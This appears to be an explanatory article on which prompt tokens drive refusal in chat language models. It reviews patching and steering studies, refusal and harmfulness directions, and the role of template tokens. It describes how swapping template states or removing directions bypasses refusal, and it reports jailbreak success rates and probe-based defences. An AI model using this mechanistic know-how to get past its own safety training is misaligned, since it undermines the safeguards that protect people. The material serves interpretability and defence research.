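# Where in a prompt refusal is triggered in language models

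## What does it mean for part of a prompt to trigger a refusal?

A refusal is a reply in which a chat language model declines a request. Developers train models to refuse after the initial training on large amounts of text, so that a model answers a question about cooking but declines one about poisoning somebody. Researchers have looked inside these models for the point at which a harmful request leads to a refusal, and several have linked that point to particular places in the text.

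In 2025, Slashdot's *One Long Sentence is All It Takes To Make LLMs Misbehave* relayed the popular claim, from press coverage, that a full stop gives a model's guardrails "a chance to kick in". This is hard to test as a description of a mechanism because it doesn't specify whether the full stop is in the user's request or the model's reply, whether the guardrails are inside the model or in separate software, or what "kicking in" means in a system that produces text one small piece at a time.

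### One request, token by token

Those small pieces are tokens: words, parts of words and punctuation marks, each with a number in the model's vocabulary. Hugging Face's developer guide *Chat templates* explains that all models of this kind, chat-trained or not, continue a sequence of tokens. A conversation therefore has to reach the model as one sequence, and software shows who is speaking by putting fixed markers, which make up the chat template, around each message. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* illustrates the template of Llama 3, a family of models with downloadable weights, with the request "What is France's capital?". Split into tokens, the whole prompt, including the markers, has sixteen positions.

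| Position | Token | Part of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | marker for the beginning of the text | opening template |
| 2–4 | marker that opens a role label, the word "user", marker that closes the label | opening template |
| 5 | blank line | opening template |
| 6 | What | instruction |
| 7 | is | instruction |
| 8 | France | instruction |
| 9 | 's | instruction |
| 10 | capital | instruction |
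| 11 | ? | instruction |
| 12 | marker for the end of the user's turn | closing template |
| 13–15 | marker that opens a role label, the word "assistant", marker that closes the label | closing template |
| 16 | blank line | closing template |

Positions 6 to 11 hold the instruction tokens. Positions 12 to 16 hold the closing template tokens, which are the same whatever the user asks. Papers also call these post-instruction tokens or the template region. The reply begins at position 17. The number and make-up of the closing tokens vary between models, so a finding about "the third closing token" in one model may have no counterpart in another. According to PyTorch's *Fine-Tuning Llama3 with Chat Data*, each Llama 3 marker has its own reserved number (128009 for the end of a turn), whereas the older Llama 2 splits its instruction tag, including the brackets, into pieces of ordinary text.

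For every position the model holds a vector, the hidden state, and revises it in a series of layers. In the notation of Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, the state at position $i$ on entering layer $l$ is $x_i^{(l)}$, and the layer makes two additions to it:

$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big)$$

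The attention term (Attn) brings in information from other positions. The second term (MLP, a small network inside the layer) works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the state at position 16 into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one of these tokens, appends it as position 17, and repeats the calculation to choose the token at position 18.

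### What one-way attention rules out

The subscript $1{:}i$ in the formula means that the state at position $i$ depends only on that position and earlier ones. The state at "capital" is therefore the same whether a question mark, an exclamation mark or a second paragraph follows it. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (Hu, Wang et al., 2026) uses this to check its method. When two prompts differ in one word, all states before that word are identical, so swapping them between the prompts should leave the output unchanged, and it does. The opening template tokens come before the request, so their states contain no information about it. For this reason, *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* (Leong, Yin et al., 2025) studies only the closing part of the template.

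A later token can still change the outcome. Position 16 may attend less to position 10 because it attends more to a token between them. The information about "capital" is then still at position 10 but has less influence on the reply.

A model processes the entire prompt before replying, whether or not the prompt is punctuated. heise online's *Grammatical errors make prompt injections more likely* instead attributes this to missing punctuation, describing a model that meets none and reads the entire prompt before its safeguards act. With one-way attention, a model can predict the next token at each position, including at a full stop in the middle of the prompt, but the software uses only the prediction at the last position. So the model can't stop at a sentence boundary and refuse. The boundary could still matter if the hidden state there collects information from the sentence before it, which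 experiments would need to test.

A sentence boundary in the reply, unlike one in the prompt, exists only once the model has generated it. The model computes each later token in a new step that takes in what it has written so far, so it can complete a compliant sentence and then begin a refusal.

Many systems also put a filter around the model, so a refusal may come from the filter instead of the model. One such filter is Llama Guard, itself a language model trained to recognise harmful content. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) describes guard models that classify requests and replies or rewrite unsafe replies. If a filter checked a reply sentence by sentence, the user would see refusals appear at the ends of sentences, even if nothing in the chat model's hidden states corresponded to them. Experiments on hidden states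 study the model's own refusals, but observations of a commercial chat service may mix these with refusals from a filter.

### Four meanings of "trigger"

Someone who says that position 11 triggers refusal may mean that information about harm is *readable* there, that the position is *necessary* for refusal, that it is *sufficient* for refusal, or that the refusal is *read out* there, meaning that the model produces the first word of its reply from its state at that position. Each claim needs a different test, and a position can pass one test and fail another.

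Generating and grading a full reply for every intervention is slow, so in nearly all the tests, researchers look at the probabilities for the reply's first token instead. Arditi and colleagues add up the probabilities of the tokens that a given model tends to start refusals with (for Llama 3, the "I" of "I cannot") and convert the sum to log-odds. But the first token can be misleading. Hu and colleagues found that after some interventions, the model began with "I'm", as in "I'm sorry", and then continued with "happy".

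Researchers usually test whether harmfulness is **readable** from a model's hidden states with a probe, a simple classifier trained on hidden states from harmful and harmless prompts. If the probe sorts new prompts correctly, the information is present in those states, but the model may not use it. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (Foo and Lee, 2026) gives a clear example from models that attach a speech front end to a text model. In one of them, Qwen2.5-Omni, the contrast between harmful and benign requests was almost perfectly readable at layer 8 (a score of at least 0.997, where 1 is perfect sorting and 0.5 is chance). Removing the contrast at that layer lowered the paper's first-token refusal score by only 0.10, while removing it at layer 16 lowered the score by 7.10.

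Foo and Lee compared layers rather than token positions, but the same lesson applies to positions. One weakness of their comparison is that the benign prompts came from templates and the harmful ones did not, so some of the near-perfect sorting probably reflects the form of the prompts. Another is that later layers may compensate when the contrast is removed from a single earlier layer. Removing it from layers 8 to 15 together lowered the score by 6.01, though layer 15 has a large effect by itself and could account for much of that drop.

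To remove a contrast, one first needs a description of it. The standard choice is the difference in means, the average state over harmful prompts minus the average over harmless ones, at a given position and layer:

$$r_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmful}}} x_i^{(l)}(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmless}}} x_i^{(l)}(t)$$

Here $t$ runs over the prompts in each set $D$. The result, $r$, is a direction in the space of hidden states. Steering means adding $r$ to a hidden state, $x \leftarrow x + r$, or removing it, $x \leftarrow x - \hat{r}\hat{r}^{\top}x$, where $\hat{r}$ is $r$ scaled to length one. If steering changes how often the model refuses, $r$ is a refusal direction. A harmfulness direction separates harmful from harmless requests whether or not the model refuses them. The formula cannot distinguish the two directions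 when the model refuses every harmful prompt in the sample and answers every harmless one. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* treats the two directions as distinct.

Steering also has an important limitation for locating what triggers refusal in a prompt. In their single-direction study, Arditi and colleagues add and remove the direction at every token position at once, so an effect shows that the direction matters to refusal but not where in the prompt it matters.

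**Necessary and sufficient.** Activation patching can test one position at a time. The researcher runs a harmful prompt and stores its hidden states, then runs a harmless prompt with the same number of tokens, overwrites the state at one position and layer with the stored one, and lets the calculation continue. For a measure of refusal $m$, a prompt $x$ and a hidden state $h$, the patching effect is the patched result minus the unpatched one:

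$$\text{effect} = m\big(x \mid \mathrm{do}(h = h_{\text{patch}})\big) - m(x)$$

The copying can go in either direction, and Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, insist that the two are not mirror images. Copying from the harmful run into the harmless one asks whether the state is sufficient to produce a refusal. Copying from the harmless run into the harmful one asks whether the original state was necessary to keep it. Some invented numbers for a single position show how far apart the answers can be:

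| Run | Probability of refusal | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompt, unpatched | 0.02 | −3.9 |
| Harmless prompt, one state from the harmful run | 0.70 | 0.8 |
| Harmful prompt, unpatched | 0.95 | 2.9 |
| Harmful prompt, one state from the harmless run | 0.90 | 2.2 |

The unpatched prompts differ by 0.93 in their probability of refusal. Inserting the harmful state raises that probability by 0.68, or 73 per cent of the gap. Removing it lowers the probability by 0.05, or 5 per cent of the gap. So this position is nearly sufficient for refusal but barely necessary. In log-odds, the effect of removing the state is 11 per cent of the gap rather than 5, because probabilities near 0 or 1 hardly change even when the underlying scores do. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer differences in the underlying scores for this reason.

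Redundancy produces this kind of pattern. If the signal at either of two positions is enough to make the model refuse, removing it from one doesn't stop the refusal, so each position looks dispensable when tested alone. If the model needs the signal at both positions, inserting it at only one has no effect, and neither position appears to matter. Networks also compensate for damage, and Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which backup components restored about 70 per cent of a lost effect. A null result at one position is therefore weak evidence that the position plays no part.

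A positive patching result can also mislead, because a state in a late layer already contains the results of all the layers below it. At the last layer, replacing the state at position 16 replaces the whole prediction for the first reply token, so that position is trivially both necessary and sufficient for how the reply opens. A patching result therefore means little without the layer as well as the position. A copied state may also be incompatible with the run it is copied into, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns, and then the output changes for reasons unrelated to refusal.

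**Read out.** This is the easiest of the four to observe. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) followed 17 refusals through the 28 layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, converting the state at each layer into a word prediction as if that layer were the last. The word "sorry" never ranked first before layer 22, and ranked first in all 17 cases by layer 23. The paper notes that this result does not identify a causal decision point. The model could have computed the refusal much earlier and only later turned it into a word.

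### The rival answers

One candidate for the trigger is the harmful word and the token next to it. Hu and colleagues report the strongest effect at the token immediately after the word that makes the request harmful, which they call the refusal onset. A second candidate, close to the popular claim, is the sentence boundary, in the prompt or in the reply. Leong and colleagues argue for a third, the closing template tokens, which they think safety training has taught models to rely on too heavily. They also cite earlier work for a fourth, the start of the reply, because safety training seems to change mainly the first few tokens a model generates.

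The last possibility is that no single place in the prompt triggers refusal. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026), adding a harmfulness direction at layer 10 made refusal words more likely for about two layers, but the effect faded before reaching the output. Adding the direction at every step of the reply brought refusals back, with a recovery score of 0.65. This suggests that refusal takes shape during generation.

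Some of this disagreement comes from differences between the tests. Hu and colleagues test sufficiency by copying states from harmful prompts into harmless ones, while Leong and colleagues test necessity by copying in the other direction. Both can be right about the same model if a signal that starts near the harmful word has to pass through the template to reach the reply.

Short prompts make the explanations even harder to tell apart. If "capital" were the harmful word in the example above, the question mark at position 11 would be both its neighbour and the sentence boundary, and the closing template would start one token later. An effect at position 11 would then fit either of the first two explanations. A prompt with the harmful word early in a long sentence, followed by another sentence, would put the neighbouring token, the sentence boundary and the closing template further apart.

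## Is refusal decided at the last tokens before the reply?

The closing template tokens became a standard place to study refusal in 2024, when Arditi and colleagues took their refusal directions from them. For each model, they calculated the difference in means between 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests at every closing template token and layer, then chose one of the resulting directions. Llama 3 8B has five closing tokens and 32 layers, so it had 160 candidates.

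They then tested every candidate on 64 further requests, half of them harmful. Among the directions that met three conditions, they chose the one whose removal most reduced refusal of the harmful requests. Adding the direction to harmless requests had to raise the average log-odds of refusal above zero. Removing it had to leave the model's predictions for harmless requests almost unchanged. It also had to come from the first 80 per cent of the layers, because a direction from the final layers might only block the word "I" at the start of "I cannot".

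In most of the thirteen models, including every Qwen and Llama 2 model, the selected refusal direction came from the last closing token. In both Llama 3 models it came from the fifth token from the end, the end-of-turn marker at position 12 in the sixteen-token example. In Gemma 2B it came from the second-to-last token.

The search couldn't show where in the prompt refusal happens. It never considered instruction tokens as candidates. And since the steering acted on every position at once, a direction taken from position 12 could be selected because of its effect at position 10.

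The closing tokens are also statistically convenient because they are the same in every prompt, so any difference between their hidden states must come from the text before them. At a position inside the instruction, one prompt may have "the" where another has "virus", so averaging over prompts mixes the effect of harm with the effect of different words. This is a good reason to measure a direction at the closing tokens, but it doesn't show that the model decides there whether to refuse.

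### Does the model attend more to the template when a request is harmful?

Leong and colleagues directly compared the instruction and the template in six chat models with 2 to 9 billion parameters: two sizes of Gemma 2, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one of the same length in tokens, as patching requires, and made separate pairs for each model because models split text differently. The paired requests match only in length, so swapping states between them transfers the topic and the task as well as the harm.

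They began with attention. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head gives every position it can read a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. Leong and colleagues took the weights that the last prompt position $T$ gives to a region $R$, either the instruction or the closing template, and averaged them over all the prompts:

$$\alpha_R^{\pm}(\ell,h)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{j}\sum_{i\in R}A^{\ell,h,j,\pm}_{T,i}, \qquad \delta_R(\ell,h)=\alpha_R^{-}(\ell,h)-\alpha_R^{+}(\ell,h)$$

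Here $A$ is the attention weight, $\ell$ the layer, $h$ the head and $j$ the prompt. The minus sign marks harmful prompts and the plus sign harmless ones. A positive $\delta$ means the head gives the region more weight when the request is harmful.

Across the models, the heads with the largest shifts tended to move weight away from the instruction and towards the template. One head in layer 17 of Llama 3 8B gave most weight to the noun "tea" in a harmless request, but to the template token "assistant" when the request was harmful. The averages over all heads are much smaller, and they differ between two of the models:

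| Region | Average shift, Llama 3 8B | Average shift, Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the request | +0.005 | +0.153 |
| Instruction | −0.050 | −0.178 |
| Closing template | +0.045 | +0.025 |

In Llama 3 8B, nearly all the attention weight that shifts away from the instruction goes to the template. In Llama 2 7B, most of it goes to the first token of the prompt, which often serves as an attention sink, a token that heads attend to when no other token has useful information for them. The main change in Llama 2 is the drop in attention to the instruction, and the shift to the template is slight, so the attention evidence is weaker for this model than for Llama 3. Leong and colleagues treat Llama 2 as a supplement to their account, in which the model takes slightly more information from the template and otherwise stops taking information from the prompt.

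### What happens when the template's contents are swapped

Attention weights show which positions a head reads from, but not whether the content there affects the reply. To test whether it does, Leong and colleagues patched the value states, the content a head reads from each position (the hidden state there multiplied by one of the head's matrices).

To measure the outcome quickly, they built a compliance probe. Its direction $d$ is the difference in means at position $T$ in the last layer, $L$, this time harmless minus harmful. The compliance score of a prompt is $m(x)=x_T^{(L)}\cdot d$. In cross-validation, the probe distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones with an average accuracy of 98.7 per cent. The score is a proxy for compliance because these models mostly refuse harmful prompts, and because they predict the first word of the reply from the last-layer state at the last position.

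The experiment starts from a harmful prompt $x^-$ and replaces the value states of one region with those from its harmless partner $x^+$. The other region keeps its original values. The normalised indirect effect is the share of the gap between the two prompts that the swap closes:

$$\mathrm{NIE}_R=\frac{m\big(x^-\mid \mathrm{do}(v_R=v_R^{+})\big)-m(x^-)}{m(x^+)-m(x^-)}$$

A value of 0 means that the swap had no effect, and a value of 1 means that the model scores the harmful prompt like the harmless one. The paper prints the two terms of the denominator in reverse order, which would give a successful swap a negative value. In the sixteen-token example, the instruction swap would cover positions 6 to 11 and the template swap positions 12 to 15. Leong and colleagues did not swap the last position because the probe reads its state directly.

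Leong and colleagues first ranked the attention heads by how much each one mattered when they swapped the template and instruction regions together, then swapped more and more heads in that order. Swapping a few heads had a large effect in the template but little effect in the instruction, and in most models the gap stayed wide as more heads were swapped. They conclude that the models' first decision about safety relies mainly on information collected in the template.

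They also copied states in the opposite direction, from harmful prompts into harmless ones, one template position and layer at a time. The states that restored most of the refusal score were mainly in the middle layers, at template positions before the last one. So the template states are needed to keep the model refusing harmful prompts, and they can also push it towards refusing harmless ones.

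To test whether the change in probe scores also meant a change in behaviour, Leong and colleagues kept the harmless template values in place while the models replied to harmful requests, and left the requests unchanged. The models complied far more often, at rates close to or above those of specialised attacks. The two Llama 3 models also complied, although they had resisted some of those attacks.

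After the swap, one reply opened with a remark about a maths problem, apparently from the harmless partner prompt, and then returned to the original request. This suggests that the swap removed more than a warning about harm. The template states evidently hold some description of the task. If a model receives a description of a harmless task at those positions, it could start complying because of that description, even if refusal is not decided there.

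Leong and colleagues then tried to make refusal less dependent on the template. They took a harm probe trained on template states and applied it to the hidden states of the reply as the model generated it. Probes from the middle layers still worked there, over at least the first 50 tokens. When the probe's score passed a threshold, the software added the harmfulness direction to the hidden state. They measured how often three kinds of attack succeeded before and after this change:

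| Model | Kind of attack | Success without the check | Success with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | fixed, hand-written prompt | 89.3% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | machine-generated ending | 62.3% | 5.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | repeated machine rewriting | 94.3% | 11.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | fixed, hand-written prompt | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | machine-generated ending | 29.6% | 3.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | repeated machine rewriting | 56.6% | 16.2% |

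These large reductions show that the information needed for refusal is still available, in a similar form, after the template. But the added check is an external repair and doesn't explain how the unmodified model reaches a refusal. The comparison also covers only attacks, so it doesn't measure how many harmless requests the check would block.

### A relay or an origin?

The template tokens lie between the request and the reply. If the model detects that a request is harmful while processing it, and the template tokens only pass the result on, corrupting those tokens will still prevent the refusal. Preventing refusal this way therefore doesn't show that the decision is made at the template tokens.

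This is a serious problem because when Leong and colleagues replace the instruction values, the template keeps its original values, which the model computed from the harmful request. The last position can still get information about the harm from the template. The instruction swap therefore tests only the direct route from the request to the last position, and the template swap tests the route through the template.

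A toy calculation shows how misleading the comparison can be. Let the harmful word produce a signal $h$, equal to 1 in a harmful prompt and 0 in a harmless one. The template tokens copy it, so $t=h$, and the last position computes a refusal score from what it reads:

$$s = 0.1\,h + 0.9\,t$$

The harmful prompt scores 1. Swapping the instruction values that the last position reads lowers the score to 0.9, a normalised effect of 0.1. Swapping the template values lowers it to 0.1, an effect of 0.9. The template therefore looks nine times as important as the instruction, although it only copied $h$. Replacing $h$ before the template tokens read it would have lowered the score to 0.

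Now suppose the template tokens make part of the decision. The request supplies two signals, $a$ for a dangerous subject and $b$ for a demand for instructions. Only the template tokens combine them, with $t=ab$ and $s=0.1a+0.9t$. Both signals are 1 in a harmful prompt and 0 in its harmless partner. The two swaps again give 0.1 and 0.9, so the experiment shows a bottleneck in both cases and can't distinguish a template that copies a decision from one that makes it.

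Interactions between the regions complicate the comparison further. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) shows that the effect measured by activation patching is the sum of the effect that passes through the patched part alone and an interaction between that part and the rest of the network. The interaction can't be assumed to be zero, because each layer adds its output to a running total and information can always travel around the patched part. A template effect of 0.9 and an instruction effect of 0.1 therefore don't mean that the template is responsible for 90 per cent of the decision.

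Better evidence comes from tracing the refusal signal through the layers. Kumar and Ahuja took prompts that had got past a model's refusal training and looked for the smallest set of changes to the hidden states that would restore refusal. Each change moved one interpretable feature of one token's hidden state towards its value in the plain version of the request, which the model refused. In the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B, six to eight changes were enough on average.

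The location of those changes depended on the layer. At layer 3, the method mostly selected instruction tokens rather than closing template tokens. At layer 7, it selected neither kind much more often than the other. By layer 15, it selected closing template tokens more often, though it still selected some instruction tokens. Gemma 2 2B gave similar results. These results are consistent with a signal that starts in the instruction tokens and moves to the template tokens around the middle of the network.

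Part of this pattern would appear in any model and for any kind of answer. Before the first layer, a template token has the same state whatever the user asked, so a very early change can only work at the instruction tokens. At the end of the network, only the last position affects the first word of the reply, so the influence has to move there at some point in between. The useful finding is that instruction tokens still dominate at layer 3 but the balance has shifted by layer 15. Kumar and Ahuja judge success by the first token of the reply and study only requests that the model had failed to refuse, so the pattern could differ for requests it refuses straight away.

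Other results suggest that the template receives its signal late. When Leong and colleagues probed the last few template positions in Llama 3 8B during failed attacks, the share of states classified as harmful started low and rose sharply in the middle layers. In successful attacks it rose only slightly. The effect that Hu and colleagues measured peaked even earlier in the prompt, just after the harmful word, and was weaker at the final position. Arditi and colleagues found that in the smallest Qwen model, with 1.8 billion parameters, attention heads important for refusal read directly from the instruction at the last token, so at least some of the information gets there without passing through the intermediate template tokens.

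Template tokens also probably don't get their special role from being part of the template. In a small test on Gemma 2 2B, Leong and colleagues ended a pair of prompts with a quotation mark. The mark was part of the user's text, but it showed strong effects in the middle layers, as the template tokens did. They suggest that a final punctuation mark can extend the template region. Models may instead use whatever neutral tokens come last to hold a summary of the preceding text.

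Models that reason before they answer have a second set of fixed tokens, which mark the end of the reasoning. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports that in some of these models the refusal signal is present earlier but drops abruptly at exactly those tokens. The tokens receive information about the earlier reasoning through attention, and certain attention heads suppress the signal there. Removing those heads raised the refusal score at the end-of-reasoning tokens and, in poorly aligned models, cut the success rate of attacks to below 10 per cent.

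The token that matters for refusal can also change with the format. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) compares a model with its reasoning mode on and off. With reasoning on, the attention behind the first generated token went mainly to "assistant". With reasoning off, the template contains an empty reasoning section, and the attention moved to the gap between its two tags. Disabling the attention heads that focus on this gap weakened refusal more than disabling random heads did. The model therefore seems to learn to use particular tokens in a particular format, which makes it hard to attribute refusal to any one token.

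*Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?* (2026) divides the prompt more coarsely, into four equal parts. In every model tested, swapping single states had by far the largest effect in the last quarter. The effect shrank when the researchers copied one token's harmless state across its whole quarter, and they conclude that no single token carries all the relevant information. That seems plausible, but a row of identical states never occurs in ordinary use, and this alone could weaken the effect. A quarter of a long prompt may also contain much of the request, so a strong effect there doesn't show that the template is responsible.

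Based on this evidence, I think the template tokens more likely relay the refusal signal than originate it. They could also process what they relay, since they have many layers in which to combine signals from different parts of the request. None of the experiments described here shows whether the model has already decided to refuse before the signal reaches the template tokens or makes the decision there from the information they receive.

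### Does the training method change where refusal is computed?

Leong and colleagues suspect that safety training teaches models to use the template as a shortcut. They compared six models that different developers had already trained, so they can't tell which part of the training would produce such a shortcut. Researchers examined training directly in two studies from 2026.

*SafeEvo* (2026) finds refusal circuits, groups of components that together support refusal, in base models before safety training. In Llama 3 8B, the components in the circuit changed gradually over the first stages of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example replies. A base model has little reason to learn a shortcut through a chat template, so part of the refusal mechanism probably forms first and training later connects it to the template. This is an inference from the order of events, because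 the study tracks components, not token positions.

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) made a more controlled comparison in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*. They trained base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B in three ways: ordinary fine-tuning on example replies, fine-tuning with added written reasoning about whether the request was safe, and preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies. They then patched hidden states between the harmful and harmless prompts in each of 256 pairs, first layer by layer and then component by component.

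The largest effects were in late layers for every model and training method, but the components that produced them differed. In the table below, components that promote refusal have positive numbers and those that suppress it have negative numbers.

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | With written reasoning | Preference optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | an attention head in layer 30 dominates (−0.33) | the layer 31 MLP dominates (+0.90) | effects spread over several MLPs |
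| Gemma 2 9B | similar effects in all components tested | uneven, with the largest effects in MLPs (−0.44 and +0.25) | similar effects in all components tested |
| Qwen3 8B | late MLPs promote refusal | the layer 31 MLP suppresses refusal (−0.36) | the layer 32 MLP promotes refusal (+0.48) |

In all three models, the refusal directions from ordinary fine-tuning and preference optimisation were more similar to each other than to the direction from training with reasoning. In Llama and Qwen, the first two methods produced a direction that was strongest in the later-middle layers and then weakened, while training with reasoning produced one that strengthened gradually through the network.

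This matters for the template question because only attention heads move information between positions, while MLPs work on each position separately. A model that relies less on late attention heads may have gathered the information it needs in earlier layers, or it may get it through heads outside the layers that Nguyen and colleagues examined in detail. They examined the five layers with the largest effects and didn't compare instruction tokens with template tokens. Their results show that training changes which layers and components compute refusal, but not whether it changes the token positions where this happens.

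The details of the component rankings are also somewhat uncertain. When Nguyen and colleagues resampled their data, the ranking was stable for Gemma trained with reasoning (correlation 0.93), but much less so for Gemma trained with ordinary fine-tuning (0.45) or preference optimisation (0.39). Between two runs of the same preference-trained Gemma model, 18 of 256 harmless prompts changed from refusal to compliance. The training data were also not fully matched, because preference optimisation used 11,179 prompts and the other methods used 20,000.

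Training with reasoning also changes which tokens come just before a refusal. The Gemma and Qwen models trained this way write a block of reasoning before they answer, even when the request is harmless, and Nguyen and colleagues had to remove it before classifying the answer as a refusal. Such a model itself generates the last tokens before a refusal, and the closing template tokens may be hundreds of positions earlier.

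## Does the model recognise harm before it decides to refuse?

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model first registers that a request is harmful and then, in a separate step, turns that signal into a refusal. The harm signal could form at tokens in the request, and the refusal at tokens in the closing template. "Recognising" harm here means only that harmfulness can be read from the model's hidden states.

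When Zhao and colleagues left the closing template tokens out of the prompt, chat models refused harmful requests significantly less often. They infer that refusal, at least in some cases, forms at the template tokens. But removing the closing template also removes the marker that ends the user's turn, so the models may have refused less because they were continuing the text instead of replying to it. The result led the researchers to compare the last token of the request with the last token of the whole prompt. In the sixteen-token example, these are the question mark at position 11 and the blank line at position 16.

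### What the model's mistakes reveal

Harmfulness and refusal can be separated only when a model makes mistakes, so Zhao and colleagues collected harmful requests that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused. The requests were plain, with no attempt to get around the model's training.

The requests that the model handled correctly gave them two reference clusters, refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones. For each mistake, they measured which cluster its hidden state $h$ resembled more. With $\mu$ as the centre of a cluster, the score is

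$$s(h)=\cos(h,\mu_{\text{refused harmful}})-\cos(h,\mu_{\text{answered harmless}})$$

A positive score means that the state looks more like that of a refused harmful request. The mistakes changed sides between the two positions:

| Mistake | Closer cluster at the last request token | Closer cluster at the last prompt token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, answered | refused harmful | answered harmless |
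| Harmless request, refused | answered harmless | refused harmful |

The states group by harmfulness at the end of the request, but at the end of the prompt they group by what the model does next. Zhao and colleagues also looked at the other closing template tokens and the tokens just before the template, but only the last request token showed the harmfulness pattern for both kinds of mistake in every model.

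They also raise another explanation for the second column. The model might revise its assessment of harm between the two positions and get it wrong. The states at the end of the prompt would then still group by harmfulness, but according to the model's mistaken assessment.

### Making harm and refusal predict different words

To test this, Zhao and colleagues calculated a harmfulness direction at the last token of the request and a refusal direction at the last token of the whole prompt. In Llama 2 the two directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1. The harmfulness direction also varied more between categories of risk than the refusal direction did. But adding either direction to harmless requests made Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3 refuse them, so refusal rates alone couldn't show that the directions have different effects.

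They solved this by adding a question after each request that asked whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. A harmful request normally leads to a refusal, but here it should lead to "Certainly", so a signal for harm and a signal for refusing push towards opposite answers.

| Request | Answer without steering | After changing the harmfulness direction | After adding the refusal direction |
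|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Harmful | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

For harmless requests, the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". That alone is weak evidence, since a direction with no effect on this task would do the same. The harmful requests are more informative, because the refusal direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No", which, taken literally, means that the request is harmless. If the direction had made the model judge the requests as more harmful, the answer would have stayed at "Certainly".

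In this test, "No" answers the question rather than declining it. The refusal direction may therefore only promote the negative and apologetic words that begin refusals in ordinary conversation, without representing a decision to withhold help.

On this reading, when a model refuses a harmless request, its hidden state still looks harmless at the end of the request, so the error arises later. When it answers a harmful request, the harm signal is present but doesn't lead to refusal. Some prompts designed to bypass refusal likewise lower the refusal score while the harm score stays high. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) explains why developers would want to know which stage failed. They need to repair the link to refusal if the harm signal is intact, but need more or better safety data if the signal is degraded, and refusal rates don't distinguish the two cases.

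### A detector that reads the harm signal

Zhao and colleagues used the harm clusters to build a detector, Latent Guard, which classifies a request by the cluster its hidden state falls into. They compared it with Llama Guard 3 8B, the separate filter model, on requests that the chat model had handled wrongly. Latent Guard was right on 75 per cent of the harmful requests reworded to be persuasive for Qwen2, and Llama Guard on 17.8 per cent. The two were closer on the other kinds of attack. Latent Guard also did well on harmless requests that the chat model had refused, which matters because a detector that flagged everything would score 100 per cent on the persuasive prompts.

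In the same study, fine-tuning models to accept harmful requests barely changed the harm signal. So a model's hidden states can still separate harmful from harmless requests after it has lost most of its tendency to refuse. This is good evidence that the signal doesn't depend on refusal. But the detector, like any probe, doesn't show that the unmodified model uses the signal to refuse.

### Harm, or how the request ends?

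The last token of a request is often a punctuation mark. If the harmful requests in a sample tend to end differently from the harmless ones, the difference in means reflects the endings as well as the harm. Zhao and colleagues mention no control for this in their summary of the study.

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave the same safety training to 1-billion-parameter models from 75 separate pretraining runs. They calculated a harmfulness direction for each model at the last token of the request. However, 84 per cent of the harmful requests ended in a word, compared with 19 per cent of the harmless ones, so the direction could partly reflect how a request ended rather than whether it was harmful.

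A simple model shows what this imbalance does. Let each hidden state contain a part $u$ if the request is harmful and a part $w$ if it ends in a word. The difference in means is then

$$r = u + (0.84-0.19)\,w = u + 0.65\,w$$

If $w$ is ten times as long as $u$, the direction contains 6.5 units of "ends in a word" for every unit of harm.

Chang and colleagues measured the size of the effect with $\eta^2$, the share of the variation along the direction that the last token explains:

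$$\eta^2=\frac{\sum_k n_k(\bar p_k-\bar p)^2}{\sum_j (p_j-\bar p)^2}$$

Here $p_j$ is the position of prompt $j$ along the direction, $\bar p$ is the average over all prompts, and $\bar p_k$ is the average over the $n_k$ prompts that end in token $k$. In 71 of the 75 runs, $\eta^2$ was between 0.97 and 0.99, so a prompt's position along the supposed harmfulness direction almost entirely reflected which token came last. In the other four runs, the last token explained only 3 to 5 per cent of the variation, and Chang and colleagues don't know what the direction represents there.

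Some signal remained after the average for each last token was subtracted. It correlated at 0.74 between models from different runs on the same data, so it wasn't just noise, though it may not have represented harm. The refusal direction, measured after the closing template, depended less on the last request token, which explained between 19 and 57 per cent of its variation.

Differences in how requests end could produce the clustering that Zhao and colleagues found. If the harmful requests that the models answered came from the same datasets as the ones they refused, the two groups would share typical endings and so cluster together at the last request token, whether or not the models registered any harm there. The effect of endings would also be strongest at that token, which is where the pattern appeared. The result from the question about harm is much harder to explain this way, because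 there is no obvious reason why a vector that mostly represents "ends in a word" would change the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Chang and colleagues' models are also small, and larger ones may be less sensitive to the final token.

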